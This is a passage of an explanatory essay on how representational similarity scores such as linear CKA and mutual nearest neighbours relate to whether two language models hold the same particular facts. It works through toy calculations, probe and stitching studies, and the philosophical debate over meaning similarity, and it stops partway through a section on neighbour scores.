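# What representational similarity metrics show about agreement on particular facts

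## What similarity scores compare, and when a model holds a fact

Representational similarity metrics compare the internal processing of two neural networks rather than their outputs. A neural network, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, turns each input into long lists of numbers, called representations, before producing an answer. A similarity metric compares the lists that two networks produce from the same inputs and gives a single score, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers use these scores to study how training data, size and architecture shape a network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used them in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to argue that the representations of capable models are converging.

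It is a separate question whether a high similarity score also shows that two models hold the same particular facts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. To answer it, we need to know something about what the scores compute and decide what it means for a language model to "hold" a fact.

### From statements to tables of numbers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms each token's list separately. In the paper's example, the prompt is "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next word using only the last token's list at the last layer, so that list must contain the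 information that makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" unlikely.

A representation of a statement is one such list, taken at a chosen layer and token position. Its length is the width of the model at that layer, typically thousands of numbers. Stacking the lists for *n* statements gives a table with *n* rows, one per statement, and a column for each position in the list. Running the same statements through a second model gives a second table. The rows of the two tables correspond because they come from the same statements, but a column in one table, such as column 40, has no particular relation to the column with the same number in the other.

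Researchers choose layers and tokens differently. Huh and colleagues averaged each layer over all the tokens of a caption, compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score; they found no strong signal using the last token alone. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used the last input token to compare 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The inputs also matter, because a table of representations depends on both the trained model and the data fed into it, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. A score therefore depends on the layer, token position and inputs as well as the pair of models.

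We can work out the scores by hand using four statements and two very small invented models. Model A has width 2 and model B has width 3.

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan. | (2, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Seven is larger than two. | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Two is larger than seven. | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |

In both models, the first column separates geography from arithmetic, and the remaining columns separate true from false. Topic makes a larger difference than truth in model A, and the reverse holds in model B. Columns in real models almost never have such clear meanings.

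### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare networks. Since the columns of two models do not correspond, they compared something that does: how similar each model makes every pair of inputs. Take the two tables *X* and *Y*, and centre them by subtracting from each column its mean. Multiply each pair of rows within a table entry by entry and add up the products (the inner product). This gives each model an *n* × *n* table of pairwise similarities, $K = XX^\top$ for one and $L = YY^\top$ for the other. Linear CKA is then

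$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The left-hand form is easier to picture: read each similarity table as one long list, and measure how closely the two lists point the same way. The score is 1 when the similarity tables match up to a common factor.

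The columns of the toy tables already average zero, so they need no centring. Each similarity table has sixteen cells containing four different values, each of which appears four times.

| Pair of statements | Similarity in A | Similarity in B |
|---|---|---|
| A statement with itself | 5 | 3 |
| Same topic, one true and one false | 3 | −1 |
| Different topics, both true or both false | −3 | 1 |
| Different topics, one true and one false | −5 | −3 |

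The numerator is 4 × (15 − 3 − 3 + 15) = 96. The squared entries sum to 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272 for A and to 4 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 80 for B. CKA is 96 / √(272 × 80), or about 0.65.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

The other common score ignores most of the similarity table and looks only at which inputs lie closest together. For each input *i*, find its *k* nearest other inputs in model A, find them again in model B, and take the share that appears in both sets. The average over all inputs is the score. In the notation of *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025),

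$$\mathrm{Align}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)\rvert}{k},$$

where $N_k^{A}(i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in model A. "Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two rows divided by their lengths, so that only the angle between them counts. A score of 1 means that every input has identical neighbours in both models and a score of 0 that no neighbour is shared, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) spells out.

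With *k* = 1 in the toy example, the nearest neighbour of "Paris is in France" in model A is "Paris is in Japan", the statement on the same topic. In model B it is "Seven is larger than two", the other true statement. The same switch happens for all four statements, so the score is 0. With *k* = 2, the two nearest neighbours of "Paris is in France" are "Paris is in Japan" and "Seven is larger than two" in both models, but in opposite order. The score ignores order, so the overlap is complete and the score is 1.

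The same pair of tables gives 0.65, 0 or 1, depending on the score and on *k*, so a reader who sees "the models are 0.6 similar" first needs to know which score was used. Part of the variation comes from using only four statements. Each has three possible neighbours, and *Back into Plato's Cave* notes that the neighbour score trivially reaches 1 as *k* approaches the full set. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 with 1,024 image–caption pairs, where a complete overlap would be a much stronger result. The two scores also measure different things at realistic sizes. CKA takes in every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring neighbours, because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much. They also report that CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment in their early attempts, even between models of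 the same kind.

### Changes that leave the scores alone

Both scores are invariant to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. Rotating all the rows of model A by the same angle around the origin preserves every inner product, as does reflecting them or reordering the columns. Multiplying the whole table by 3 makes every inner product nine times larger, but the denominator of CKA grows by the same factor, and the order of neighbours stays the same. This invariance is deliberate, since the numbering of a network's columns is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect two training runs to produce the same axes.

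Both scores can also compare models of different widths, for a similar reason. A table with 2 columns and a table with 3 columns both produce a 4 × 4 table of similarities, and the scores are calculated from those 4 × 4 tables. But *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) warns that depth and width can confound similarity scores, which then need suitable baselines.

Stretching one column and leaving the rest alone can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues decided against a score that stays the same under every invertible linear map (any mixing and stretching of columns that a second map can undo). They proved that such a score gives the same result for any full-rank tables once the width reaches the number of inputs, so it would be useless for comparing a few hundred statements in a model thousands of columns wide. They also trained ten copies of a small image classifier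 from different random starting points and used each score to match every layer in one copy to its counterpart in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the best of the scores based on canonical correlation, an older technique, found it 15.1% of the time. But on Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, all the scores they tried did reasonably well.

The two scores respond differently to a shift, which adds the same vector to every row. Centring removes the shift from CKA. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) record in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, that the effect on neighbours depends on the measure of closeness. A shift doesn't change straight-line distances, but it can change cosine similarities. Adding 10 to the first column of model A without centring again leaves the statements' relative positions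 unchanged but makes all four rows point in nearly the same direction. The small remaining angles now reflect truth more than topic, so the nearest neighbour of "Paris is in France" by cosine similarity becomes "Seven is larger than two", and the score at *k* = 1 jumps from 0 to 1.

CKA and neighbour-based metrics also respond differently to nonlinear changes in distance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such a change, applied to all distances, can lower CKA while preserving the order of the distances and therefore every set of neighbours.

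### Readouts, probes and stitching

A similarity score compares two tables but doesn't measure what information a person or a later layer could extract from them. Three other tools address that question.

A readout turns a representation into an output. It can be part of the model, such as the final step that converts the last list into probabilities for the next word, or a function that a researcher fits afterwards. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the columns. To fit one, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) describe in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, a researcher chooses a target value for each input, then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum as close to the targets as possible, with a penalty on large weights. If the target is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, the weights (0, 1) match it exactly in model A,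 and the weights (0, ½, ½) do so in model B. Harvey and colleagues observe that the changes that don't affect CKA are close to those that leave the accuracy of such a readout unchanged, and they show that linear CKA amounts to an average agreement between readouts over many possible targets.

A linear probe tests whether particular information can be read from a model's representations. A researcher trains a small classifier on representations with known labels, then checks whether it labels new ones correctly. The probe receives only the representations as input, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. When a probe succeeds, the representations at that layer contain the information in a form simple enough for the probe to read.

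Model stitching joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a simple map, trained to convert the first model's representations into the second's format. If the combined model performs well, the two representations are compatible up to that map. Huh and colleagues trace the method to a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined image models trained on different datasets with little loss and found early layers easier to exchange than late ones. In the toy example, an exact map from A to B halves the first number and writes the second one twice. So two models can be perfectly stitchable yet share no nearest neighbours at *k* = 1. The map shrinks topic and stretches truth, so it is not a rotation with uniform scaling, and both scores are sensitive to that.

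### Three senses of holding a proposition

A proposition is what a statement means, and it can be true or false. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are different sentences with different rows in the table, but they express the same proposition. What would it take for a model to hold that proposition?

An internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) lays out the argument for attributing beliefs to models based on their output: many models correctly answer what the capital of France is, so it is natural to say they know it, and because knowledge is a special kind of belief, they have beliefs. But the paper adds that belief is a particular kind of state with truth as its standard, so a false belief is defective as a belief.

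Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, more or less, before anyone treats it as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to be right. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same verdict when the wording changes and the opposite verdict under negation. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. Their conditions concern what one finds inside a model, but they also help to separate three weaker things that people mean when they say that a model "has" a fact:

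- *Asserting.* The model gives the same verdict on the proposition across paraphrases, negations and changes of word order. One correct answer is not enough, because it may hang on the wording.
- *Encoding.* A probe can read the proposition, or its truth value, from the representation.
- *Using.* The model relies on the proposition when it works out something else.

Use is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Suppose a researcher edits the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model represents the sentence as false, and the model starts to recommend the newspaper. That would be evidence that the advice depended on the edited representation. The example is hypothetical, but they cite real experiments of the same form,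 in which researchers shift a candidate truth representation towards falsity and check whether the model's true-or-false judgements get worse.

Whether models agree on a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, can depend on how agreement is judged. One hypothetical model answers "Canberra" however the question is worded, but books a flight to Sydney when a user wants to visit the parliament in the Australian capital. A second has been trained to decline all questions about Australia, so it asserts nothing, yet a probe reliably tells "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from the same sentence about Sydney. A third answers correctly and books the right flight, but a probe on its middle layers does no better than guessing, perhaps because the model retrieves the fact later or stores it in a form that a linear probe misses. Judged by what they assert, the first and third models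 agree. The second and third differ both in what they assert and in what a probe can read.

Real measurements show some of the same gaps. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The original test statements contained no negations. When the researchers added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes were therefore not detecting truth in general. High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks that a model encodes a fact, at least until someone has tested the probe with varied wording.

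Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information they encode. They trained a probe to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, against 55% with shuffled labels. When they removed the part of the representation that carried this information, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the predictions changed, depending on the procedure. They conclude that the models share the information but barely use it. However, the probe had found only a little information to begin with, since always guessing the more common label would have scored 62.9%. It also predicted whether a model would answer correctly, not whether a particular statement was true. The result still shows that a model can encode readable information and make little use of it.

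### A score over many inputs, a question about one

Anyone who can send a model questions can check whether it asserts a fact, and can also compute many of the measures that compare two models by their outputs. Similarity scores, probes, stitching and deliberate edits require the model's internal numbers, which companies that offer a model only through a chat window or programming interface do not normally release. Published results therefore come almost entirely from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and applying these results to closed models is an extrapolation. Huh and colleagues took their language models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and Usama and Chang compared open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

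Klabunde and colleagues stress that two models can have similar representations but different outputs, or the reverse, so access to the internals does not settle what they show. Agreement on a fact concerns one proposition, whereas CKA sums over every pair of inputs and mutual nearest neighbours averages over every input. Usama and Chang complain that the evidence for convergence rests almost entirely on such dataset-wide scores. Klabunde and colleagues suggest looking at each input's share of the neighbour score before averaging, but that share depends on which other statements lie nearby. In the toy example, it is 0 for "Paris is in France" at *k* = 1, although a readout correctly classifies that statement as true in both models.

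The question is what a score computed over hundreds or thousands of inputs can show about whether a model holds a single proposition, in any of the three senses.

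## The argument from similar representations to shared facts

The best-known reason for expecting capable models to agree on facts is that they all learn from the same world. Huh and colleagues call their version of this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the world that produced them. The hypothesis holds that as models train on more data and more tasks, their representations have to capture more of that world and so become more alike. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

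Getting from there to shared facts takes more. The closest that Huh and colleagues come is a remark on hallucination, the tendency of language models to output false statements. If models are converging on an accurate model of reality, larger ones should hallucinate less, provided that the training data are a sufficiently lossless and diverse record of the world. They add that this may not come to pass. Spelled out, the argument would go like this:

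1. As models become more capable, their representations grow more alike.
2. This happens because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world.
3. Particular facts, such as which city is Australia's capital, are part of the world, so a good enough model of it includes them.
4. Two capable models will therefore hold the same facts, even if the training data of one leave some of them out.

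Huh and colleagues argue for the first two claims. Treating a similarity score as evidence of factual agreement requires the other two as well.

### Why capable models might converge

When several models learn from one dataset, the stronger ones may develop similar representations just because they are better at picking up its quirks. Quanta Magazine explains that convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they are learning about the world, and convergence between text and image models is better still. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. They also gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours its representations shared with those of the vision models.

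Huh and colleagues name three pressures that would make models' representations more similar. The first is the number of tasks. Fewer representations can support a thousand tasks than ten, so models that do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Predicting text from the whole internet amounts to a huge number of tasks, and some of them depend on particular facts. For example, a model will be better at continuing embassy addresses, parliamentary reports and quiz questions if it represents Canberra as Australia's capital. The second pressure is model size. If there is a best representation for a given objective, a small model may be unable to express it, but large models can all get close. The third is simplicity. Two huge models could fit the same data in different and needlessly complicated ways, but deep networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency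 strengthens with size.

These pressures don't affect general structure and single facts equally. Simplicity could even lead a model to get a fact wrong. "A country's capital is its largest city" is a simpler rule than a list of exceptions, but it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model will learn the exception only from data about Canberra, or about things that depend on it.

The measured similarity between language and vision models is also modest, reaching only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) has since challenged the reported convergence on statistical grounds. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the original paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar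 information by design, which most data do not. Isola responds to such doubts by arguing that cases of convergence are more compelling than cases without it, because science looks for universals. That may be a good research strategy, but it is less helpful for finding out whether two models agree on one fact, which requires looking for the exceptions.

### What learners recover in an idealised world

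Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a mathematical result about a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events. Nobody sees the events directly. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Both conversions are one-to-one, meaning that the same event always gives the same picture and the same sentence, and different events never share a picture or a sentence.

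The learner in this world is contrastive, which means that it learns by comparing pairs. It sees some pairs of observations that occurred close together in time and others drawn at random, and has to tell which are which. It gives each observation *x* a representation *f*(*x*) and uses the inner product of two representations to score the pair. For the best possible learner,

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c,$$

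where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. It is positive when two observations occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative when they do so less often. If one sentence makes up 10% of observations, another makes up 20%, and the pair makes up 6% of close pairs, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 3.

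Each sentence and each picture stands for exactly one event, so each has the same probability as its event. A text model and an image model therefore have the same table of inner products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so linear CKA between the two models would be exactly 1.

The result requires enough data, successful training and a world smooth enough for inner products to express the table. It also concerns contrastive learners, whereas language models mostly learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive learners pick up co-occurrence too. As a real example, they counted which colours appear near each other in small photographs and got roughly the same layout of colours as in language models' representations of colour words. Both layouts resemble the one in human perception.

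*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues do not make clear which representation the models are converging on, since a probability distribution over events is not a representation. The formula partly answers this, because two models can share a table of pointwise mutual information. But the table covers only pairs. Suppose that three officials each vote yes half the time. In one country, the first two vote independently and the third votes yes exactly when they disagree. In another, all three vote independently. Any two officials produce each combination of votes equally often in both countries, so the tables are identical, but "the third official votes yes whenever the other two disagree" is true only in the first country.

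### Inferring what the corpus leaves out

The usual explanation for how a model could hold a fact that its training data never state is that facts constrain one another. If Canberra is the capital, that affects where the embassies are, where parliament sits and where a newly elected member has to fly. These consequences stay in the corpus even if every sentence that states the fact is deleted, and a model might infer the fact from them.

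Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can piece together facts that their training data doesn't state. They worried that models would recover dangerous knowledge this way even after developers removed it from the training data, but they used harmless facts in their tests. In one task, they gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos each a meaningless label, such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 short examples about the distances and compass directions between the labelled cities and known ones. They left out known cities within 2,000 km and added noise so that the model could not simply match the distances to memorised figures. One distance narrows a labelled city's location to a circle on the globe, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually identifies the city.

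The researchers repeated this with ten copies of the model. When the researchers asked what a label stood for, the copies named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. The copies also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, a task that also requires linking the city to its country. They did this without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training, not while answering.

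Another task used simulated coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence, so a single example reveals little. The fine-tuned models' probabilities were enough to tell the two coins apart in 22 of 24 cases. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that more capable models can infer more, although the two may differ in more than size.

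This is good evidence that a model can assert and use a fact that no training sentence states. But the experiment made it fairly easy. Thousands of examples bore on each city, and the answer was a famous place that the model already knew a lot about. It had to learn that a new label belonged to Paris, not learn about Paris from scratch. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and they thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. Those models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from their success rates. But any model still needs evidence to infer a fact, and some facts leave very little. If a corpus omits a minor poet's middle name, nothing else in it may help a model work out the name.

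Related experiments show that models can also infer things that are false. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and the model replied in German when prompted as that chatbot. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another, in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds and it began to act more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A model that fills gaps by coherence infers whatever fits the data it has, and in this case the inference was reasonable but false.

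### When two corpora describe the same events differently

The idealised result assumes that both models learn about the same events through one-to-one observations, but this assumption can hold even when the two corpora contradict each other. Suppose that a minister leaves office, and that one corpus always has "the minister resigned" where the other has "the president sacked the minister". Each sentence still stands for exactly one event, and the two sentences occur equally often alongside reports of other events. If we pair them as descriptions of the same event, as Huh and colleagues pair pictures with captions, the models have the same table of inner products and a CKA of 1, even though they have learned conflicting accounts of why the minister left.

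So even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that the two models share a pattern of co-occurrence, whatever the sentences mean, and not that they share propositions. (It doesn't cover feeding both models the same sentence, since each was trained only on its own version.) *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, that scores based on how representations vary together cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. The problem is to explain why an internal state that responds to horses, and also to cows on a dark night, represents horses rather than horses-or-cows. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to consider how models use their representations in tasks.

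A corpus can also describe different events in the same words. Suppose that police fire first at some protests and protesters fire first at equally many others. Trials of police officers follow the first kind of protest four times as often as chance would predict, and the second kind half as often. A learner whose corpus distinguishes the two recovers both ratios, 4 and 0.5. If another corpus says only "shots were fired" for both, its learner gets a single ratio of 2.25, the average. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis in terms of a hidden space from which generators produce every observation, and notes that most methods of comparing representations assume that learning inverts these generators. A learner can't do that from the sentence alone when two events produce the same sentence. It might still infer who fired first from context,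 such as a later report that officers stood trial, but it would then be relying on coherence again.

If the corpus omits an event, the table has no row for it. Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot converge on the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. For example, an image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that similarity is limited by the information the two sources share and the capacity of each model. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the similarity scores between language and vision models. But we can't identify which facts are missing from a limit on overall similarity.

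"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that larger models will reflect the biases of their training data more accurately, rather than exaggerate them. This also complicates the argument because, if so, two models trained on corpora with opposite slants should each reproduce their own corpus's slant more faithfully as they grow.

A defender of the argument could reply that real corpora overlap a great deal and that a capable model need not treat every sentence as true. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites two studies in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on further data that confirmed the reliable sources and contradicted the others. So a model trained on two conflicting accounts of an election might come to favour the one that fits the rest of its training data. This is a serious reply when the corpus contains independent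 evidence. But if one side's account dominates and everything else in the corpus agrees with it, I expect the same process to favour that account whether or not it is true.

### An older version of the dispute

Philosophers argued over a similar step in the 1990s. Paul Churchland held that closeness between a neural network's activations captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how this could work across two minds. They argued that comparing positions in two activation spaces requires knowing that the spaces have the same dimensions, and that deciding when two dimensions mean the same thing is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

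Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a measurement much like today's scores. They computed the distances between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlated the two lists of distances, without comparing individual dimensions. On their view, points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points. They trained small networks to sort colour samples into five categories, using four different encodings of the input. The distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 across three of the encodings. However, those three encodings were already correlated at about 0.6 or more, and every network learned the same colour labels. The experiment shows that networks trained to give the same answers can have similar geometry, but it doesn't test whether networks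 with similar geometry give the same answers.

Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question, because it compares spaces whose dimensions are neurons, while they had asked about dimensions of meaning. Similar neural geometry might go with similar content, but that has to be argued for. They also gave an example of two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore see no principled answer in Churchland's theory to how many such differences there can be before the two concepts stop being similar. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* describes this as a problem about the different histories individuals may have.

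The coherence argument is a partial reply. Someone who knows where both places are can work out the distance without having read it, much as the fine-tuned models inferred Paris. This isn't possible for someone who has never heard of Guadalajara.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be very useful even if we could measure it. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. They guess that Churchland would answer that he wants to replace the traditional questions about meaning, not solve them. That may be fair for comparing concepts, because two people who place Nebraska close to Kansas and far from Portugal can talk about it well. But whether they agree on a given statement about Nebraska is still one of the traditional questions. Similarly, two models could have very similar concepts of Canberra,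 Sydney and a capital city, and disagree about which city is the capital.

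## What a score implies about a single fact

Two models that disagree only about which city is Australia's capital will still have a high similarity score, and we can calculate roughly how high. For kernel alignment, we start by rewriting the score as an average over many questions that a researcher could try to answer from the representations. For mutual nearest neighbours, the calculation is mostly counting.

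### CKA as an average over labellings

Collect the target values of *n* statements, such as +1 for true and −1 for false, in a list *z*. Harvey and colleagues fit a linear readout to each of two models, using the same targets, and compare the outputs. The readouts behind CKA differ slightly from an ordinary regression, because their weights *w* maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw-\frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

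The first term rewards outputs that align with the targets, and the second penalises large weights. Neither term requires the outputs to match the targets in size. The best weights are $X^\top z/(nb)$, so the outputs are $K_Xz$ up to a constant factor, where $K_X=XX^\top$ is the model's centred table of pairwise similarities. The output for a statement is therefore proportional to the sum of all the labels, each multiplied by the similarity in $K_X$ between its statement and this one.

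In the toy example with Paris and the number seven, model A's output for "Paris is in France" on the truth target is 5 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 4, and model B's is 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8. Over all four statements, the outputs are (4, −4, 4, −4) for model A and (8, −8, 8, −8) for model B, which differ only in scale.

Harvey and colleagues measure agreement on a single target by the inner product of the two sets of outputs:

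$$\langle K_Xz,\,K_Yz\rangle = z^\top K_XK_Yz .$$

They then average this over many targets. If the labels of different statements are uncorrelated and each has variance 1 ($\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]=I$), the average is the trace of $K_XK_Y$, the numerator of CKA. Normalising by the corresponding averages for each model compared with itself gives CKA exactly. So linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between two models' readouts over targets with uncorrelated labels.

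Labelling each statement by a fair coin flip meets the condition. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to label 1,000 statements. One separates true statements from false ones, another separates statements about Australia from the rest, and almost all of them correspond to no question anyone would ask. The average gives the true/false labelling the same weight as every other.

The toy example shows that this can lower a score as well as raise it. Models A and B agree perfectly on truth and on topic, yet their CKA is only 0.65. Model A's outputs are four times as large for topic as for truth, while model B's are twice as large for truth as for topic, so the two models diverge on any target that mixes topic and truth, as most labellings do.

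We can also choose a target that is 1 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0 for every other statement. Each model's readout is then the Canberra statement's row in that model's similarity table, and the inner product of the two rows measures how similarly the models relate that statement to the others. Adding up these inner products over all the statements gives the numerator of CKA again. Each inner product is the closest that CKA comes to measuring agreement on one statement, but it doesn't show whether either model represents the statement as true.

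Someone interested in truth could drop the average and compute $z^\top K_XK_Yz$ for the truth labels alone. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a fixed target may be fruitful when a researcher has a particular hypothesis, and they leave the choice of suitable targets to future work. They also give a formula for averaging over patterned targets, $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$, where $K_z$ describes how the labels of different statements vary together. This would suit facts better than independent random labels, since "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" cannot both be true. But a score for the truth labels is still a sum over all the statements.

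### The targets with the least agreement

An average can hide a bad case, so it helps to know how bad the worst one is. Harvey and colleagues show that, among targets of length 1, the highest and lowest possible agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

$$\tfrac12\left(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X\right),$$

and that the corresponding eigenvectors are the targets themselves. A standard numerical routine finds both.

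The smallest eigenvalue is never above zero. If every statement has the same label, centring makes both readouts zero everywhere, so their agreement is zero even when we compare a model with itself. We can therefore learn little from a value of zero, but a negative value means that the two readouts point in opposing directions on some target.

Suppose two models each have a single feature, which is +1 for the 500 statements the model represents as true and −1 for the other 500. The models differ on 50 statements, 25 in each direction. Their features have a correlation of 0.9, so their CKA is 0.9², or 0.81. The worst-case target is zero on the 950 statements where the models agree. On the other 50, it is positive where only the first model represents the statement as true and negative where only the second does. In this simple case, the eigenvector identifies the disputed facts without anyone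 having to know them in advance.

Real representations also differ in how they encode topic, style and sentence length, and a worst-case target would mix these differences. Statements with large entries in that target might be worth checking, but a large entry would not show that the models disagree about whether the statement is true.

### A thousand statements and one disputed feature

A larger invented example shows how little one fact contributes to the score. Suppose a model represents 1,000 statements using 100 yes/no features. Each feature is a column with +1 for half the statements and −1 for the other half, and no two columns correlate. One column marks which statements the model represents as true. A second model starts as a copy of the first, and we change only its truth column.

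Reversing the sign of the truth column swaps true and false for every statement, but CKA stays at 1 because the change is a reflection. If we instead replace the column with an unrelated one, 99 of the 100 features still match, so CKA is 0.99. However, the second model's readout for the original truth target is now zero for every statement, so the agreement between the two models' readouts is zero.

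Changing one statement's truth value reduces the correlation between the two truth columns from 1 to 0.998. CKA depends on the square of that correlation, and truth is one of 100 features, so the score is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.998², or about 0.99996. The change also slightly unbalances the column and creates tiny correlations with the other 99, but including these effects doesn't change the first six decimals. The table applies the same formula to larger changes, assuming that they leave the truth column balanced and uncorrelated with the others.

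| Statements with a different truth value | Truth values that match | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.99996 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.9964 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 900 | 10% | 0.9964 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1 |

The score falls until half the truth values differ and then rises again. Two models that differ on 100 truth values have the same CKA as two that differ on 900, because a readout fitted separately to each model can give the truth column a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other.

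The models give opposite answers about all 1,000 statements if their later layers use the column in the same way, but they give the same answers if the second model's later layers also reverse the column's sign. CKA is 1 in both cases because it doesn't take those layers into account.

The effect of truth on the score also depends on the size of that feature, because a column's weight in CKA grows with the fourth power of its size. If the truth column held ±½ instead of ±1, replacing it with an unrelated column of the same size would give a CKA of 0.9994. With ±2, it would give 0.86. So if truth is a prominent feature in both models, a difference across the whole truth column can be visible in the score, but a disagreement about one statement still won't be.

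Real scores are seldom as high as 0.99, which leaves more room for disagreement. In this example, a CKA of 0.9 would allow ten of the 100 features to be unrelated between the models, and truth could be one of them. Conversely, replacing the 99 other features and keeping truth would reduce CKA to 0.01, even though the two models would still represent exactly the same statements as true.

### How far one statement moves the neighbour score

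For mutual nearest neighbours, start again with two identical models, 1,000 statements and *k* = 10, and move one statement somewhere else in the second model. There are three ways in which this can lower the score:

- The statement's own list may lose all ten of its neighbours. That costs one full statement out of 1,000, or 0.001.
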